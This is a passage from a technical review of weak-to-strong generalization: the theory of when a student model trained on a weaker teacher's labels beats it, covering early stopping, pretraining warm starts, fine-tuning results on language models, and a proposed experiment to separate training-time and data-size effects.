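The data also have to satisfy an expansion condition. Within one true class, consider a set containing a fraction p of the inputs that the teacher labels correctly. The neighbors of this set must include more than a fraction cp of the inputs that the teacher labels incorrectly. The theorem needs this only for sufficiently large sets that the student's own classifiers can pick out. If the student always gives neighbors the same label, then

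student's error rate ≤ rate of disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2),

where α is the teacher's error rate. Disagreement raises this bound, whereas in Charikar and colleagues' inequality it lowers the bound on the student's error.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, with a teacher that compared how often "incredible" and "horrible" appeared. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the measured c was 0.85. The theorem applies to a student that disagrees with the teacher or treats neighbors inconsistently on at most about 29% of the reviews. A tighter version of the bound put the student's error rate at no more than 5%, and its highest error rate in five runs was 4%. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time, the bound was 37%, and the student's highest error rate was 35%.

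A partly trained student can meet these conditions. At the start of training, the student may disagree with the teacher too often to meet them. If it later reproduces every pseudo-label, it must give some neighboring inputs different labels, because mislabeled inputs have correctly labeled neighbors. The theory is therefore compatible with a gain that appears and then disappears, but doesn't predict when either happens.

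### Misfit during training

In the original two-direction example, the student can represent the teacher, so its misfit and gain are both zero at convergence. Charikar and colleagues' inequality holds there. The table uses the learning-fraction formula to show what happens before convergence.

| Time t | Misfit | Gain | Gain at least as large as misfit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −0.900 | No |
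| 1 | 0.198 | −0.086 | No |
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.079 | No |
| 7.3 | 0.078 | 0.089 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.054 | Yes |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The inequality is false until about t = 3.6. At t = 1 it would put the student's error at −0.098 or lower.

The misfit is misleading at this stage because it combines two kinds of disagreement. At t = 1, about 0.110 of it is in the fast direction, where the teacher is nearly right and the student hasn't caught up. The other 0.088 is in the slow direction, where the teacher is wrong and disagreeing with it helps. By t = 7.3, almost all the misfit is in the slow direction.

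Late in training, the inequality holds but is very loose, because the misfit shrinks much faster than the gain. At t = 500, the gain is about 300 times the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues' rule for choosing among students would also fail if used to choose among checkpoints of one student. The teacher's error is the same for every checkpoint, so the rule would select the checkpoint with the largest misfit, which is the untrained student. The inequality can't hold when the misfit is larger than the teacher's error, so comparing the two would reveal that it fails at t = 0 and t = 1. The comparison would miss the failure at t = 3, where the misfit is below the teacher's error.

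The 100-dimensional random-feature example behaves similarly. Under Oliveira and Paquette's formulas, the misfit at t = 10⁷ is about 0.044 and the gain is about −0.043. At t = 10⁸, both are about 0.00064. By then the student has learned almost all of the teacher's degree-2 part and almost nothing of higher degree. It is close to the projection of the teacher onto a subspace that contains the truth, and for that projection the gain equals the misfit.

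### Replacing the fixed set with an ellipsoid

The inequality also holds for a partly trained student if we choose the set of functions to suit the stopping time. This is a derivation from the learning-fraction formula, not a published theorem. It starts from Ali and colleagues' result that a student stopped at time t exactly minimizes a penalized loss. In terms of the student's coefficients aₖ and the teacher's bₖ, that loss is

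Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ)² + Σₖ aₖ² / (exp(λₖt) − 1).

Let R be the value of the second sum for the stopped student. The functions for which this sum is at most R form an ellipsoid, which is a convex set. No function in the ellipsoid can be closer to the teacher than the student is, because it would have a smaller misfit and no larger penalty, and so a lower total loss. The stopped student is therefore the closest point to the teacher within the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid also contains the truth, meaning that

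Σₖ cₖ² / (exp(λₖt) − 1) ≤ R,

Charikar and colleagues' proof applies unchanged and the gain is at least the misfit.

The penalty is larger in slow directions, so the ellipsoid is shorter in those directions than in fast ones. In the two-direction example, the truth is at distance 1 along the fast axis.

| Time t | How far the ellipsoid extends along the fast axis | Contains the truth? |
|---|---|---|
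| 1 | 0.57 | No |
| 3 | 0.88 | No |
| 7.3 | 3.1 | Yes |

The student overtakes its teacher at t = 1.43, the gain exceeds the misfit from t = 3.6, and the ellipsoid contains the truth from about t = 4.1. Containing the truth guarantees the inequality, but both the inequality and a gain can occur without it.

The random-feature theorems assume that the truth lies in the fastest K directions. Under that assumption, the ellipsoid eventually contains the truth if the teacher has some component in a slower direction that the student can learn. That component makes R shrink more slowly than the truth's penalty, which shrinks like exp(−λ_K t). In the reversed example, where the truth is in the slow direction and the student never beats its teacher, the truth is always outside the ellipsoid.

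The pseudo-labels determine the ellipsoid but not whether the truth is inside it. If the truth were instead (0.8, 0.6), the pseudo-labels would be the same and the misfit at t = 7.3 would still be 0.078, but the gain would be −0.245.

A similar argument applies to a fully trained student with a ridge penalty, where convergence alone doesn't guarantee the inequality. With the best penalty for the two-direction example, 0.033, the fully trained student's gain of 0.079 exceeds its misfit of 0.054. With a stronger penalty of 1/7.3, the gain of 0.056 is smaller than the misfit of 0.090, because the penalty keeps the student within an ellipsoid too small to contain the truth.

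### Which conclusions need a training time

A theory of the fully trained student can establish that a copying student's gain tends to zero, because that result concerns only the limit of training. The misfit inequality is also reliable for a fully trained linear layer whose features can express the truth.

Some limits on the gain, such as Medvedev and colleagues' lower bound on the student's error, hold no matter when training stops. Oliveira and Paquette prove a similar result for their error formula. For any target or activation function, the formula never gives a student error below the square of the teacher's error.

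Comparing students by their misfits is less reliable, because the students have to be at comparable stages of training. Suppose a researcher trains two copies of the student in the two-direction example for the same number of steps, but gives one a learning rate ten times smaller. When the faster copy reaches t = 7.3, the slower one is at t = 0.73. The faster copy has a misfit of 0.078 and a gain of 0.089. The slower copy has a larger misfit, 0.277, but its gain is −0.185, so it performs worse than its teacher.

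A formula that predicts the gain before convergence has to include the stopping time. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an exact one for any student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, which includes gradient descent stopped at a fixed time. The gain equals the teacher's error, minus the part of that error the student learns, minus the error the student would have after training on true labels for the same time, plus a term for the interaction between the two subtracted quantities.

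This interaction term is always zero for a projection onto a subspace, but it can be nonzero for other linear students. According to the paper, leaving it out can reverse the sign of the predicted gain for a ridge student. The same happens with early stopping. In the two-direction example at t = 1.3, the formula without the term gives a gain of 0.020, but the true gain is −0.019.

A theory that predicts no gain at convergence doesn't rule out a gain earlier in training. Ruling out any gain requires a proof that covers every stopping time, like the one for a best-fit teacher whose student learns all directions at the same speed.

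## Whether fine-tuned language models show the same pattern

When researchers fine-tune a language model on a much smaller model's labels, the larger model's accuracy on the true labels often rises and then falls. This looks like the pattern in the theorems. But the clearest measurements, from 2023, don't establish that the gain would vanish at convergence, or that training time, rather than the amount of data, determines when it shrinks.

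Fine-tuning departs from the theorems' assumptions in several ways. The student starts from pretrained weights instead of zero, and its features can change as it trains. To measure this change, Burns and colleagues used the true labels to train a linear classifier on the student's internal features. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained features and 78% after they fine-tuned the student on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole student on true labels gave 82%, so the weak labels closed 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. However, Moniri and Hassani note that fine-tuning a large model often leaves its features nearly fixed, in which case the simpler theory may be a fair approximation.

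The student also trains on little data, for only a few passes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a typical setup, with Qwen-14B as the student, at most 10,000 pseudo-labels per task and two passes through them. With 32 examples per step, that is at most 625 steps. A model with about 14 billion weights could fit all 10,000 labels and still differ from its teacher on new inputs.

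The losses also differ. Most of these experiments use classification tasks, or preference tasks in which the model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, the pseudo-labels are the teacher's class probabilities, so a student would minimize the loss by reproducing them exactly. The earlier logistic-regression example showed that copying doesn't depend on squared error, so the difference in loss matters less than the starting point.

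### Why the starting point matters most

Medvedev and colleagues' lower bound on the student's error doesn't cover a student with pretrained output weights, which may already contain information that the teacher lacks.

Suppose the truth is (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate is an easy skill and the second a hard one. The teacher has only the easy skill, so it is (0.6, 0) and its error is 0.64. The student has only the hard skill, so it starts at (0, 0.8) with an error of 0.36. Training on unlimited pseudo-labels moves both coordinates toward the teacher's, so the student learns the easy skill and forgets the hard one. The table gives the student's error under the learning-fraction formula, adjusted for the nonzero start. The faster direction has an eigenvalue of 1 and the slower one 0.01, except in the middle column, where both are 1.

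| Time t | Learns faster than it forgets | Equal speeds | Forgets faster than it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 0.45 | 0.146 | 0.230 | 0.441 |
| 3.7 | 0.001 | 0.609 | 0.943 |
| 100 | 0.256 | 0.640 | 0.689 |
| ∞ | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 |

For a student that starts at zero, the lower bound on error with this teacher would be 0.307. The pretrained student's error falls below that even when the two speeds are equal, where a student starting from zero never beats a best-fit teacher. If the pretrained student learns much faster than it forgets, its error nearly reaches zero. Pretraining therefore allows a much larger gain, but the gain is still temporary because the end point is the same in every column.

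The last column shows why it isn't enough to compare the student with its teacher. At t = 0.45 the student is still well ahead of the teacher, but it is worse than it was before it saw any pseudo-labels. Burns and colleagues found real cases of this in chess, where some strong models solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning on much weaker models' moves than they did without any fine-tuning.

### Adding an easy skill without losing a hard one

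Moniri and Hassani analyze a nonlinear version of this example, with the target

y = g(⟨β, x⟩) + h(⟨γ, x⟩).

Here β and γ are perpendicular directions in the input space. β is easy to find because g has a linear trend. h has no linear trend (an example is z² − 1 for a Gaussian z), so a network with random weights gets almost no signal about γ from its first gradient step. The paper's analogy is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, where vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the task, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but transfers from other tasks.

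Teacher and student are both two-layer networks, and each takes one gradient step on its first layer. The number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension. The teacher starts from random weights, and Moniri and Hassani prove that its first layer aligns with the direction β while its alignment with γ tends to zero. The student's first layer already has a component along γ from pretraining. After one step on the teacher's labels, it has components along both directions that do not tend to zero.

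The theorem is about the alignment of the weights and doesn't prove that the student's test error is lower than the teacher's. Moniri and Hassani also remark, without proving it, that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget γ.

How the student would forget the hard component depends on the loss. The paper's loss is minus the average product of the pseudo-label and the student's output, and it has no minimum. In a purely linear version with fixed output weights, each step would only add a multiple of the teacher's weights to the student's. The hard component would keep its size, but the easy one would grow without limit and outweigh it. Under squared loss, which the table uses, the hard component itself shrinks.

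### A theorem about warm starts

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the student for more than one step. It uses a single-index model, in which the target y = f(⟨v, x⟩) depends on the input x only through a single direction v. The function f has no linear or quadratic trend, as with z³ − 3z. The teacher uses the same f but a somewhat wrong direction. The student keeps its weight vector at length 1 and takes one gradient step on each fresh pseudo-labeled example.

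A student that starts at random does worse than any teacher that has a fixed positive correlation with the truth, because in the limit of high dimension, training doesn't change the student's distance from the truth, even with true labels. Yao and colleagues model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabeled inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to v, the student starts close enough to the truth that the pull toward it can outweigh the teacher's bias.

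For a student that starts in this region, they prove that after T steps

expected squared distance from the truth ≤ cᵀ D₀ + (1 − cᵀ) D₁,

plus a term that vanishes in high dimension. D₀ is the squared radius of the region, and D₁, which is smaller, depends on the teacher's bias and the step size. The factor c is slightly below 1, so the bound falls from D₀ toward D₁ as training continues. It never rises. The theorem therefore describes an improvement followed by a plateau and doesn't predict a later decline. It doesn't cover convergence either, because the number of steps is a fixed multiple of the input dimension, and cᵀ stays above zero.

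The bound guarantees that the student is closer to the truth than its teacher only if the student was already closer at the start. To see why, let D be the teacher's distance from the truth. Inside the region, Yao and colleagues prove that

⟨gradient, w − v⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v‖² − φ‖w − v‖,

where w is the student's weight vector, the gradient is that of the loss on the teacher's labels, μ measures the curvature of the loss and φ limits the teacher's bias. At the teacher's own weights this gradient is zero. If the teacher is inside the region, it follows that D is at most φ/μ. But D₁ includes the term 2φ²/μ², so the bound can never fall below 2D², twice the teacher's squared distance. If the teacher is outside the region, the student, which starts inside, is closer to the truth from the beginning.

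The same issue affects the main simulation of training length, which uses 200 dimensions and 2,000 steps. The teacher's correlation with the truth is 0.5 (an angle of 60°). The successful students start with correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 (about 46° and 26°), so they are ahead of the teacher before training begins. Training first brings them closer to the truth, and then they drift slowly back toward the teacher's level. A student that starts with a correlation of 0.1 never overtakes the teacher.

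In another of their simulations, a student starts behind its teacher and overtakes it at learning rates between about 0.0001 and 0.001. At much smaller rates the student hardly moves, and above about 0.01 every student ends up at a distance of about 1.4 from the truth, as far away as a random vector. This collapse is different from overfitting through too many passes, which Yao and colleagues compare it to, because a student that copied a teacher whose correlation with the truth was 0.5 would end at a distance of 1.

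### Pretraining length in language models

Yao and colleagues also tested language models, varying how long the students were pretrained rather than how long they were fine-tuned. They used 154 saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with 1-billion-parameter models from the same families as teachers. The tasks were to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two replies. Each student trained once on 4,000 pseudo-labeled examples, for about 250 steps. The researchers describe the main body of the model as frozen, with a linear layer on top producing the predictions.

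Students fine-tuned from the earliest pretraining checkpoints (about the first 15 for Pythia) did worse than their teachers. Student accuracy rose with further pretraining, passed the teacher's and then leveled off with some fluctuation. This supports the claim that the starting point matters, but it is not evidence about when to stop fine-tuning, because every student trained for a single pass.

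They also tested whether a checkpoint's features predict how well the student will do. For the first 50 checkpoints, they fitted a linear classifier to the features and compared its accuracy with the student's accuracy after weak-to-strong training. Depending on the model and task, the classifier's accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy, while the checkpoint's ordinary evaluation loss accounted for 26% to 45%. The classifier was the better predictor in three of the four cases, and the two were almost equal in the fourth, OLMo on helpfulness.

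### Accuracy during fine-tuning

The most detailed measurements of the effect of training length are still those of Burns and colleagues. They report the performance gap recovered, the measure introduced in the background section. If the teacher is 60% accurate and the strong model 80%, 15 points of this measure correspond to 3 points of accuracy.

One of their tasks was to train reward models, which score a chatbot's replies, on the data used for ChatGPT. When student and teacher were close in size, the student's accuracy typically rose throughout training. When their sizes were far apart, accuracy often rose at first but began to fall well before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best point, chosen with true labels, raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points, a large change for a task where students usually recovered only about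 10%.

The decline began during the first pass, so repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain it. The student must have been learning something from the teacher's labels that made its predictions on new inputs worse. This is the language-model result closest to the theorems, which also assume that the student never sees an example twice.

Burns and colleagues found the same pattern in 22 language datasets covering topics such as ethics, sentiment and commonsense reasoning. They trained each student for up to two passes over the data. Stopping when accuracy on true labels was highest recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when accuracy on held-out teacher labels was highest. Stopping based on the teacher's labels therefore captured only about a third of the available benefit. They caution that the best accuracy during a run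 may be slightly overstated, because picking the highest point on a noisy curve favors lucky measurements.

In chess, the students trained for five passes over 50,000 puzzles, or about 7,800 steps, with no early stopping. They recovered more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was only slightly smaller, but almost none when the teacher was one of the smallest models. Gains therefore don't always require early stopping. However, five passes may not be enough for convergence, and the results don't show whether the students had performed better earlier in training.

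### Signs of copying

A decline in accuracy could mean that the student is copying its teacher's mistakes, or that long fine-tuning damages what it learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues' data on agreement suggest at least some copying. A perfect student would agree with a 70% accurate teacher on 70% of inputs. The students in their experiments agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right, often by a noticeable margin, so they must have shared some of its mistakes.

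Larger students agreed less with the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, even without early stopping. If copying depended only on what a student can represent, we would expect larger students to agree with those mistakes more. One possible explanation, based on the theorems about learning speeds, is that a small model's mistakes lie in directions that a large pretrained model learns slowly. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with artificial teachers, students generally gained more when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate, which fits this explanation.

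They also warn that the results may be too optimistic about models that learn from people. Language models are trained on a lot of human writing, so human errors may be much easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors. In the theorems' terms, human errors could lie in fast directions, in which case no stopping time would remove them.

A change to the loss can provide much of the benefit of early stopping. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. For large gaps in model size, stopping with true labels instead of teacher labels added about 15 points to the gap recovered without this term, but only about 5 with it. This agrees with the earlier comparison between early stopping and ridge penalties, in which a suitable penalty kept most of the gain at convergence.

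### What later experiments add

Later papers often recommend limiting training on weak labels, but their experiments tend to fix the length of training in advance. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concludes from its error bounds for classification that the student should avoid excessive training. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that strong models overfit to weak labels in three families of language models on two mathematics benchmarks. It proposes improving both the labels and the questions, which closed the whole gap for some models. Better labels would help whether the student trained for too many steps or on too much data, so we can't tell from this result which one causes the overfitting.

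The evidence on the amount of data is also hard to interpret. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite Busbridge and colleagues' finding that the gain shrinks as teacher-labeled examples accumulate. But if a student uses each example once, doubling the number of examples also doubles the number of training steps, so either the extra examples or the extra steps could shrink the gain.

A limited training set may also preserve the gain in language models, as it can in Oh and colleagues' convolutional networks. The student makes only two passes over at most 10,000 pseudo-labels, and either the small dataset or the short training could keep it from copying its teacher.

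### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the number of training steps, the number of pseudo-labels and the penalty strength independently, using one teacher and one student. For example, they could train on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million pseudo-labels, testing four penalty strengths, including zero, at each size. With three random seeds per combination, that makes 48 runs. Saved checkpoints would cover the different training lengths without extra runs.

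All the runs should continue for the same number of steps, well past the point where the training loss stops falling. After 3,000 steps of 32 examples each, a student with 1,000 pseudo-labels has seen each one 96 times, while a student with a million has seen less than a tenth of them. Comparing students at this point holds training time fixed and changes only the data. The learning rate should be constant, because a checkpoint from the middle of a run with a decaying rate isn't equivalent to a shorter run. The penalty should pull the weights toward their pretrained values, not toward zero.

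If training time limits the gain, the students with the most data and no penalty should peak after a similar number of steps and then decline toward the teacher's accuracy. If having little data preserves the gain, students with 1,000 pseudo-labels should stay more accurate than the teacher however long they train, and the final gain should shrink as the dataset grows. If a penalty can replace early stopping, the student trained with it on a million pseudo-labels should stay near its peak accuracy until the end. More than one of these could be true, and the experiment would then measure how much each contributes.

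Two sets of control runs would help explain any decline. The first would train the student on true labels for the same number of steps. If its accuracy also fell, the cause would be the long fine-tuning rather than the teacher's mistakes. The second would train the student on labels with as many errors as the teacher makes, but placed at random. If the student declined much more with the teacher's labels than with these, it would be learning the pattern in the teacher's mistakes.

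The researchers would need true labels to measure this. With 10,000 test examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points, small enough to detect the 3-point difference in the earlier illustration. They should choose the best checkpoint on a separate set of true labels, to avoid the upward bias that Burns and colleagues describe. They should also test the student before fine-tuning, because a student that beats its teacher may still have lost some of its original ability.
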